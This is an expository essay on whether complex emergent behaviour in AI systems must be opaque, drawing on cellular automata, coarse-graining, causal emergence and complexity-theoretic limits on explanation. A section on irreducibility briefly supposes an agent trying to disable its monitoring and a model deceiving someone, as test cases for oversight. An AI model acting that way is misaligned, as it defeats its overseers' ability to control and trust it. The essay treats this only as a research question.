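# The trade-off between emergent complexity and interpretability in AI systems

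## The claimed trade-off and its terms

The trade-off between complexity and interpretability is a supposed limit on what people can build and still understand. If a system has enough interacting parts to do things nobody planned, supposedly nobody will be able to work out why it does them, and if it is simple enough to follow, it will not do much worth explaining. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, July 2026) states that "Complexity and interpretability rarely coincide". The researchers work in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. They take the trade-off as a premise and argue that groups of language models writing to each other escape it.

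Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already described this worry in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), as a tension between creativity and control in search processes that keep producing new things. They wrote that such a process may end up so far from its starting conditions that its products seem impossible to predict, but that it might also have higher-level regularities people could learn to exploit. Whether the claimed trade-off exists depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and researchers use nearly all of those terms in more than one way.

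### Networks, models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output becomes an input for other neurons. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its error with a score called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

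A large language model is a neural network that has learned in this way to predict the next word of a text. Programmers don't enter facts by hand, such as that apples grow on trees. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify how the network learns but not how it should reach a result, so the finished parameters still look like random numbers. An agent is a language model with memory, tools and the ability to act over many steps. An agent collective consists of many agents that influence each other through messages or shared files.

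### Two uses of "emergence"

Emergence is common in complex systems. CSET's examples are ant colonies, market prices and bureaucracies. Someone who studied the ants, traders or clerks one at a time would struggle to predict how the whole behaves. A car has little emergence, because someone who knows its parts can explain how it works.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence only if it permits a coarse-graining, and that surprising behavior alone is not enough. A coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables and still follows its own rule. For example, a molecular account of water tracks the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

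Since 2022, people who study language models have also used "emergent" to describe an ability that small models lack and that appears suddenly in larger ones. The usual example is three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues quote figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers at Stanford argued in 2023 that the jump came from how the answers were scored. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. CSET accepts this result but points out that an almost-correct sum is of little use, and that the researchers devised the smooth measure only after the jump had appeared.

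Krakauer and colleagues argue separately that a jump in scores, even a real one, counts as emergence only if the network has reorganised internally in a way that allows a shorter description. A program missing its final control loop starts working as soon as a programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

They also distinguish two ways that structure arises. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce something intricate, as molecules do in a fluid. Brains, economies and language models are examples of "knowledge-in" emergence, where the system absorbs its structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually on a vast body of human text, so an impressive performance may only reproduce what was in that text. Checking whether it does requires examining the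 mechanism as well as the behaviour. Their candidate for genuine emergence is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because a later study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

Both definitions of emergence in complexity science build in an answer about the trade-off, in opposite directions. If emergence means that the whole is hard to predict from its parts, as in CSET's account, then every emergent system is opaque in at least one respect, and the trade-off is partly true by definition. If emergence means that a short predictive description exists, as in Krakauer and colleagues' account, then anyone who finds that description can understand the system. A definition that leaves the question to evidence has to assume less.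 One such definition is that emergent complexity is structured behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and appears in none of them.

### Between order and noise

The definition specifies "structured" because unpredictability alone does not make behaviour complex. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (Dehghani, 2025) compares a pure sine wave with white noise, the hiss of an untuned radio. One line of algebra gives every future value of the sine wave. Nobody can predict the next value of white noise, but there is nothing in it to explain beyond its overall statistics, so both signals are simple by this definition. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols, is therefore a poor guide to complex behaviour, because it is highest for random strings, whose shortest description is about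 as long as the strings themselves.

*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) uses a better measure, the excess entropy. For a long sequence of symbols, let h(L) be the average uncertainty, in bits, about a symbol when one has seen the L − 1 symbols before it, and let h be the uncertainty that remains however far back one looks. The excess entropy is the sum of h(L) − h over all L, which is the total amount one learns from context. For a fair coin, h(L) and h are both 1 at every length, so the excess entropy is zero. It is also zero for a sequence that only repeats one symbol. Strict alternation between two symbols has an excess entropy of one bit, the information about which symbol came first. English prose scores much higher, because each additional word of context further reduces the uncertainty about the next word.

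Feldman and colleagues surveyed a range of mathematical systems and found that the relation between randomness and structure differs from one kind of system to another. They found no universal curve in which complexity rises from order to a peak and then falls as randomness takes over. Randomness and structure can also occur together. In Dehghani's example, a chaotic system moves erratically from moment to moment but traces an orderly shape over the long run. Any judgment of a system's complexity also depends on a coarse-graining, which is a choice of which details to ignore, because people must make that choice before they can separate regularity from randomness.

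*Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) concludes that no single number is enough to measure complexity. It lists conditions for complexity (many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and openness to the environment) separately from the products they may give rise to, which include self-organisation, memory, adaptive behaviour and modularity. Including modularity complicates a simple trade-off between complexity and interpretability, because division into modules makes a system easier to understand, as it does for a mechanic working on a car.

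### What makes behaviour interesting

The claim is about systems that do something interesting, and that word needs a definition as well. The most exact one comes from research on open-endedness, the capacity of a process such as biological evolution to go on producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the standpoint of a given observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer keeps a predictive model and improves it by watching. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error about the product that appears at time T, when the observer has watched only up to an earlier time t. The two conditions are then:

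- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). A model frozen today will always meet something that it predicts worse.
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. A longer history makes any given product less surprising.

Noise does not stay both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing static is learnable, but it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the distribution of the dots. If someone keeps switching it to random, unrelated channels, it becomes novel again but is no longer learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, was both novel and learnable. During training it kept finding moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who studied those moves improved, and the program went on to find others that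 beat them.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An average player eventually stops learning from such a program because its style has become too strange to imitate, and an oracle that already knew perfect play would never see anything new in it. If no observer could ever learn from a system's behaviour, it would not be open-ended for anyone, however elaborate the behaviour was. Hughes and colleagues conclude that machines that surpass people will interest humans only as far as humans can learn to understand them. On this definition, behaviour cannot be both interesting and totally opaque.

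That weakens the trade-off less than it first appears to, because learnability concerns only prediction. A Go player can learn from AlphaGo's moves without knowing anything about the network that produced them, and the observer in the definition could itself be a program whose predictions no person can follow.

Other proposals also depend on an observer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat a thing as interesting when there is more to learn about it, given what the learner already knows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a measure of the structure, as opposed to randomness, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could meet the definition of Hughes and colleagues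 by producing novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to distinguish interesting behaviour from capability, meaning how well a system does its tasks by some stated score. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, review several decades of rival definitions and report that there is no agreed measure of open-endedness.

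### Reading the parts, explaining the mechanism, predicting the whole

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can read a system's parts, explain its mechanism or predict its behaviour. Najarro and colleagues find similar strands in the literature, under the names legibility, causal traceability and predictability. Opacity is the lack of any one of these, and much confusion comes from not saying which one is missing.

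Chess shows that a system can have readable parts and an explainable mechanism and still be hard to predict in detail. A child can learn how the pieces move in an afternoon, and after a game a good commentator can explain why a sacrifice on move twenty won it. But nobody can write down the moves before the game. Less detailed predictions can be easy, since almost anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner.

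A single line of algebra can be just as hard to predict. The rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 4, and repeat" is fully visible, and is a special case of a model that biologists use for population growth. Yet after ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.530, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. Conversely, researchers can forecast quite accurately how a language model's loss will fall as they add data and computing power, although nobody can interpret the parameters.

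*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque in practice, to users without the skill to question them, from systems that are opaque in principle, to every human being. It places virtually all systems that learn from large datasets in both groups with respect to core aspects of their training and functioning. Better tools and teaching could remove the first kind of opacity. A real trade-off would have to concern the second kind, or at least opacity that is very hard to remove.

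### Three strengths of the claim

The strong claim is that complex behaviour requires opacity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, comes close to this claim by calling opacity intrinsic to the mathematical complexity of modern models, beyond any opacity caused by secrecy or poor documentation. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) comes nearer to giving an argument. Researchers who have the algorithm, the data, the code and every weight at every step still cannot predict how a network's training will go. Stein and Raidl trace this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. The outcome is sensitive to the initial weights; in one set of experiments they cite, the choice of starting distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. Training also involves feedback, because the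 correction to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, and each correction alters the next round for all of them. The outcome also depends on the training data. Without these features, networks would no longer learn as they do, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

The word "may" is theirs, and the claim needs it because they are describing the process of learning, and a finished network could be easier to understand than the process that produced it. They also grant that a system can have a tractable coarse description even when its fine detail resists analysis, as when ecologists write equations for whole populations of predators and prey and ignore the individual hunts. Even if a feature contributes to opacity, complexity may not require that feature. The strong claim is universal, so one system that is clearly complex and clearly interpretable, in whichever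 sense is at issue, would refute it.

The weak claim is that a readable system can be good, but an unreadable one built with the same data and computing power would be better. The size of the difference may vary from task to task. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the gap in performance between opaque and explainable models is often small, and that the organisations using them choose how much opacity to accept. Even a small gap is consistent with the weak claim, however, and results on credit scoring or fraud detection may not carry over to writing software. Capability is also different from complexity. A pocket calculator is extremely capable at arithmetic, and its designers can explain every step. A study that finds readable models less accurate therefore supports the weak claim without showing anything about emergent behaviour.

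Those who deny the trade-off hold that complexity and interpretability are independent, meaning that the complexity of a system's behaviour does not predict how well people can understand it. They can accept that today's large models are hard to understand and attribute the difficulty to how engineers happen to build and train them, or to the immaturity of the tools for studying them. A single system that is both complex and readable would refute the strong claim that no system can be both, but establishing independence would require examples across the range of complexity. It would be evidence against independence if researchers who measured carefully kept finding that more readable systems had less complex behaviour.

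The evidence in the paper that opened this discussion already contradicts the strong claim if "interpretability" means understanding a system's individual parts. Najarro and colleagues observe that a small lookup table is enough to explain a cell in a classic cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by the same fixed rule, while many such cells together can produce highly complex patterns. Their opening sentence can be true of these systems only if "interpretability" means explaining the mechanism of the whole or predicting what it will do.

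## Simulations whose rules are fully known

Cellular automata are the simplest test of the claimed trade-off because everything about their parts is known. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, so a table of eight entries defines the whole system, and there are 2^8 = 256 such tables. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed these automata in the 1980s, numbered each one by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

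### Two rules worked out by hand

The tables for Rule 110 and Rule 90 look much alike:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, Rule 110 produces these rows over its first eight steps:

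```
step 0   000000001
step 1   000000011
step 2   000000111
step 3   000001101
step 4   000011111
step 5   000110001
step 6   001110011
step 7   011010111
step 8   111111101
```

Step 4 comes from applying the table to the 1101 in step 3. The 0 just to its left is in the middle of the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The next four cells are in the middle of 011, 110, 101 and 010, so they also become 1. Each step is equally easy to work out, but it is hard to tell from the table what happens later. Over hundreds of steps, a regular background forms, and small patterns travel across it and change one another when they collide.

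Rule 90 ignores the cell's own value. The new value is the exclusive-or of the two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The same kind of start gives:

```
step 0   000010000
step 1   000101000
step 2   001000100
step 3   010101010
step 4   100000001
```

This rule has a shortcut for computing later states. If five adjacent cells are a, b, c, d and e, and ⊕ means exclusive-or, then after one step b becomes a ⊕ c and d becomes c ⊕ e. After two steps, c becomes the exclusive-or of those, a ⊕ c ⊕ c ⊕ e. Since c ⊕ c is 0, this simplifies to a ⊕ e. Two steps of Rule 90 are therefore equivalent to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. Repeating the argument shows that a cell's state 2^k steps ahead is the exclusive-or of the current states of the two cells 2^k places to its left and right. This matches step 4 above, where the two 1s are four places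 either side of the start.

Rule 90 can be advanced a million steps in seven jumps, one for each power of two in the sum 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64 = 1,000,000. The shortcut works for every starting row, including random ones from which Rule 90 looks like static. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 110. A person can read both rule tables equally well, so knowing that a system's rules are readable is not enough to tell whether anyone can predict its behavior.

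### How Rule 110 can carry out any computation

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can perform any computation that any computer can. Matthew Cook published a proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). The necessary ideas and tools took several years to develop, according to Wolfram Science, the website for Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), Cook turned the proof into an explicit procedure for converting a program into a starting row.

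Cook's construction is a chain of translations that begins with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Cook translates this machine into a tag system, which repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front, and adds symbols to the end that depend on the one it read.

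The tag system then becomes a cyclic tag system, which Cook invented for the proof. It uses only two symbols, Y and N, and cycles through a fixed list of strings, one per step. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its working string and, if that symbol was a Y, adds the current string from the list to the end. With the list "YN, Y" and a starting string of Y, the working string becomes YN, then NY, then Y. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the rest of the proof into two results: some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems that includes that one.

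For the last translation, Cook used the travelling patterns, known as gliders. Groups of gliders in the middle of the row represent the current string of Ys and Ns. An endless stream of gliders from the right carries the list of strings, and another from the left acts as a clock. If the front symbol is a Y, the collision lets the next string through and the clock gliders fix it in place at the end of the data. If it is an N, the collision blocks the string. Cook had to work out the spacing so that each collision produces the right debris. With this construction, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the simulated Turing machine halts.

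Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether Rule 110 will ever produce that sequence of fourteen digits. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

The proof rules out interpretability in the sense of a general method for long-range prediction, but provides it in another sense by explaining, collision by collision, how a very intricate system works. Cook described the row in terms of gliders and rarely mentioned individual cells. Choosing the starting rows also helped, because someone given an unfamiliar row could apply the same table and have no idea what the system was computing.

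### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut. Finding its state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of other work. Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by their long-term appearance: class 1 settles into a uniform state, class 2 settles into repeating or nested patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 has local structures that move and interact. Based on computer experiments, Wolfram suggested that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible, that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that they are the reason science has struggled with complex systems.

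The definition is somewhat imprecise because it isn't always clear how to compare the work done by two different kinds of computer. Universality helps to make it more precise. With the original conversion from Turing machines to Rule 110, simulating a program could take exponentially many steps, but Cook reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced this to a polynomial number in 2006. A method that could always turn a million steps of Rule 110 into a few would therefore speed up every computer program about as drastically, which computer scientists have proved is impossible.

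That result concerns all starting rows taken together, but Rule 110 is trivial to predict from some of them. For example, a row of 0s stays that way forever. Irreducibility also concerns exact prediction of every cell, which scientists seldom need.

### Predicting an irreducible system at a larger scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether less exact questions about these automata are easier to answer. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), describes the method in full.

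They grouped the cells of an automaton A into blocks of N and looked for a way to replace each block with a single symbol. Call this replacement P. It counts as a valid coarse-graining if there is a simpler automaton B that keeps pace with A. Running A for N steps and then applying P must give the same result as applying P first and running B for one step. For any three adjacent blocks x, y and z, this means

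P(A^N(x, y, z)) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z)),

where A^N(x, y, z) is what the middle block has become after N steps. The equation must hold exactly for every possible combination of blocks. A replacement that gives every block the same symbol satisfies it automatically, so they excluded that one.

Rule 146, a class 3 rule that appears random, is an example of a success. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and replaced each block with a 1 if all three cells were 1 and with a 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Each step of Rule 128 covers three steps of Rule 146, so a block will be solid (all 1s) after 3t steps only if every block within t places of it is solid now. This shortcut's predictions are always right, but they don't include any of the fine texture between the solid stretches.

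Another of their examples, Rule 184, is a toy model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next space is empty. In blocks of two cells it reduces to three states that roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one valid coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Twelve of these look random, but Rule 154 and its relatives belong to class 2, so even rules that look simple can fail. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they failed on these 16 because of limited computing power.

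There are 65,536 possible replacements for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that abandons a candidate as soon as part of it breaks the equation. On an ordinary laptop, it covered all blocks of up to seven cells, which they estimate would take the older method about 10^27 years. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16 rules that had none. There is still no way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

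The figure of 240 makes these systems sound more predictable than they are, because it includes coarse-grainings that carry almost no information. Rule 110 is the important case because it is the only elementary rule known to be universal, apart from its mirror image and colour reversals. It can never produce the sequence 01010, so Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced that block with a 1 and all other five-cell blocks with a 0. The coarse system goes to all 0s after one step and stays there. This is a correct prediction about an undecidable system, but it is only that 01010 will not reappear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

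They also found that many blocks make no difference to the long-run behaviour of Rule 110, so they can be merged. With blocks of twelve cells, merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible states. This helps, but it only reduces the work by a constant factor, and the system remains undecidable.

A universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, gave a better result. Albert and Culik had left part of its rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they could coarse-grain the automaton to a system that tracks three kinds of persistent structure. So an irreducible system can have a nontrivial, predictable large-scale description. Whether it has a useful one depends on the system and the question being asked.

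### Measuring what a coarser description adds

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a coarse description is possible, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel asks whether it can be better than the detailed one. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he measures how tightly causes and effects are tied together at each level of description. He calls it causal emergence when they are tied more tightly at a coarser level.

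Take a system with four states that moves at random within two pairs. Each row of the table gives the chance of going from one state to each of the others:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hoel's score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is how certain the next state is, given the present one. Here each row has an uncertainty of 1 bit, out of a maximum of log2(4) = 2 bits, so determinism is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Specificity is low when many states lead to the same few effects. It is the uncertainty about the next state when all four starting states are equally likely, as a fraction of the maximum. All four next states are then equally likely, so specificity is 2/2 = 1. The score is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5.

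Merging A with B and C with D gives two states, each of which always leads to itself. Determinism and specificity are then both 1, and the score rises from 0.5 to 1, so the system has a causal emergence of 0.5. An earlier version of the theory, from 2013, multiplied the score by the logarithm of the number of states. That gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit for the detailed description and 1 × 1 = 1 bit for the coarse one, so systems like this had no causal emergence under that version. Hoel presents dropping the logarithm as an improvement, since the coarse description removes some uncertainty.

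The new version also records where the gain comes from. Merging only A and B raises the score from 0.5 to about 0.58, and merging C and D as well raises it to 1, so the two steps contribute about 16% and 84% of the total gain. Hoel calls the entropy of these shares, here about 0.63 bits out of a possible 1, the system's emergent complexity. It measures how widely the gains are spread over levels of description, and a system can score highly without doing anything interesting.

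One objection is that the coarse description does better only because its task is easier, since it predicts the pair perfectly but can no longer tell A from B. Hoel answers that prediction and causation are different. Someone who knew the position of every air molecule in a room could predict the thermostat's reading, but the reading required a particular temperature, not a particular arrangement of molecules. Even if one accepts this, the gain depends on noise or on several causes sharing an effect. Hoel grants that it disappears when each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Rule 110 has no noise, so any gain there would have to come from different rows that turn into the same row.

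Critics also objected that the 2013 version depended on the assumption that every state is equally likely, which is true of few real systems. Hoel still recommends that assumption but reports that the new score can detect causal emergence without it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) raises a more general difficulty, which is that different measures of emergence can rank the same system differently and the result depends on the choice of coarse-graining. Choosing the coarse-graining that does best on some score makes the choice less arbitrary, but only for that score, and several coarse-grainings may do equally well.

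The method also needs a lot of computation because it searches through the possible groupings of states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and twenty in more than 50 trillion, and a row of just ten cells has 1,024 states. Hoel offers an approximation that avoids the search and suggests applying the theory to neural networks, but the paper's examples have eight states. A high score also wouldn't mean that a person could understand the coarse description.

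### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to find the right level of description from data. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, the way neuroscientists study a brain. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so a simulation could track all of its roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment. The "behaviours" they studied were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

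"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain injuries. All three of the video games tested still started after the loss of any one of a little under half the transistors, and none started after the loss of any one of about as many others. The small remainder were each essential to one game but not to the others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which one game needs at that point and another doesn't. A brain study with similar results could mistake one of them for a component dedicated to Donkey Kong, but the game is in the program and no part of the chip is specific to it.

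Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for finding the main patterns in the activity did pick up the chip's clock and its memory read and write signals. None of the methods recovered the organisation a textbook would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

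Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip, perfect recordings and the power to change any part at will, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. They still went wrong, because they compared single transistors with whole games and skipped the levels in between. The chip's engineers understand it because they built it out of parts within parts, the arrangement that the economist Herbert Simon thought made complex systems comprehensible. The chip therefore shows that complex behaviour does not require an opaque mechanism. Researchers who study neural networks could make the same mistake as Jonas and Kording, because they have the same complete access but no design documents that explain the parts.

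The warning has limits. Jonas and Kording mostly applied standard methods without adapting them. An investigator who suspected that the chip did arithmetic could have designed experiments to find the adder. A chip also often fails completely when it loses one transistor, while brains and neural networks usually tolerate minor damage much better.

### Whether irreducibility defeats interpretability

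Some AI safety writers argue from irreducibility that studying a model's internals will never make it predictable. They compare an advanced AI agent and its surroundings to an ecosystem, in which so many things affect one another that no simpler model can forecast the exact outcome. If the agent and its surroundings are together irreducible, no analysis of its weights can predict what it will do faster than running it in those surroundings. They point to the Human Brain Project, an expensive European brain simulation effort that fell far short of its original ambitions.

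The comparison with ecosystems makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it. Even if an AI system is universal in principle, it may be easy to predict on most of the tasks people give it, just as Rule 110 is easy to predict from a row of 0s. Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular cases. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. The argument also concerns only prediction. People may be able to explain afterwards what they could not predict, as with a game of chess, and an explanation of how a model came to deceive someone would still be valuable.

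The most important reply to the irreducibility argument is that useful prediction may need only a coarse description. An operator who wants to know whether an agent will try to disable its monitoring doesn't need to know every word it will write. People who make the argument often accept this. They expect coarse models to give reliable but limited predictions, and would rather rely on simple measures such as restricting what an agent can do. The remaining dispute is whether researchers can find good coarse variables inside the network.

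Rule 146 looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple and informative large-scale description of it. The simple description they found for Rule 110 is correct but nearly useless. People can only find out by studying agents whether "will this agent disable its monitoring?" is more like a question about solid blocks in Rule 146 or one about gliders in Rule 110.

### From eight table entries to billions of weights

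Rule 110 refutes the strong claim as it applies to readable parts. Systems with known rules are much weaker evidence about how often complexity and interpretability go together in trained networks, because their complexity comes from a different source.

Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute their success at coarse-graining cellular automata to the short rules that generate them. The full table for blocks of four cells in an elementary automaton takes 16,384 bits to write out, but a short program can generate it from the original eight bits. As the blocks get larger, the table becomes more regular relative to its size, and a valid coarse-graining becomes easier to find. Using blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, but only about one in 16 million tables of the same size drawn at random, with no short rule behind them. They have strong numerical evidence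 that this regularity makes coarse-graining easier, but no proof.

A language model is somewhere between those extremes. Its weights don't come from an eight-bit rule, but they aren't random either, because they reflect text that is full of regularities. We therefore can't assume that language models are as easy to coarse-grain as cellular automata, and the limits that description length places on explanations need separate arguments. However, a coarse description of a language model can meet a lower standard. Israeli and Goldenfeld required theirs to be right in every cell from every possible starting row, while someone overseeing a model can use one that is usually right in the situations where the model will actually be used.

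## Proofs about the length and cost of explanations

A language model's weights aren't random, so the model may have a description much shorter than the list of its weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), measures the shortest such description as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f correctly on every input. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. No general method can find K(f), but the length of any program that computes f is an upper bound on it.

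### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f. The explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is below a threshold representing how much a person can take in. According to the Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input.

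The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition of K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than K(f), which contradicts the definition, so f and g must differ on at least one input.

Rao also derives a lower limit on the size of the error, but it is weak. On its worst input, the explanation must be off by at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. It must therefore give at least one wrong answer if the model answers yes or no. When outputs are real numbers, the smallest difference can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the limit guarantees almost no error.

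For example, suppose a model takes 20 bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd, except on ten randomly chosen inputs, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 178 bits. The description "it checks whether the number of 1s is odd" leaves them out, so it is much shorter and, as the theorem requires, wrong, but it still predicts the model's output correctly on 99.999% of inputs.

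### Counting functions and descriptions

A counting argument gives a much stronger result, but for a different kind of function. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Its full table has one bit for each input, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^999 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, which is just under 2^1000, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than 1 in 2^1,047,576 of the functions can therefore be described by a program that short. Even slight compression is rare, since fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

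Allowing some errors barely helps. The chance that a randomly chosen function agrees with a guess fixed in advance on more than 52% of inputs is below 1 in 2^1200. There are fewer than 2^1000 short descriptions, so almost certainly none of them does noticeably better than a coin toss.

Rao uses the same method to prove that short explanations of a random function are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The theorem as stated also covers explanations almost as long as the full table, which is too broad. A description that lists 60% of the answers and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. The calculation supports the theorem only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or about 189,000 bits in this example.

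None of this applies directly to trained networks, because they are not random functions. A function that is not random can have a short description even when its table looks irregular. In the table for parity, changing any single bit flips the answer, but the function can be described in one line as adding up the bits and reporting whether the total is odd.

Large networks are also far from random by this measure. A language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^1000 possible inputs, a number with about 4,700 digits, and its table needs an entry for each one. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each occupy 16 trillion bits, a number with 14 digits. Every large network that anyone can store is therefore among the tiny minority of functions whose descriptions are much shorter than their tables.

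Sixteen trillion bits is still far too many to read, so a readable description of a network would have to be much shorter than its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a reason to expect that one exists. A network can only do well on new examples by exploiting regularities in its training data, and regularities permit compression. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it but never learn to generalise.

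Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a short description, such as a compressed computer file, may not help anyone understand. The table for Rule 110 is another example. They therefore treat their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, as a conjecture.

Rao's results on smooth functions need a similar qualification. One way to describe a smooth function is to divide its inputs into a grid and record one value for each cell. If the output changes by at most 1 when the input moves a distance of 1, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 64 cells for two input variables and about a trillion for ten. These counts apply only to this crude method. A function that averages its inputs has a short formula, no matter how many inputs there are. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error for any smooth function, but it can only hold for the hardest ones, since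 a constant function is smooth and trivial to describe.

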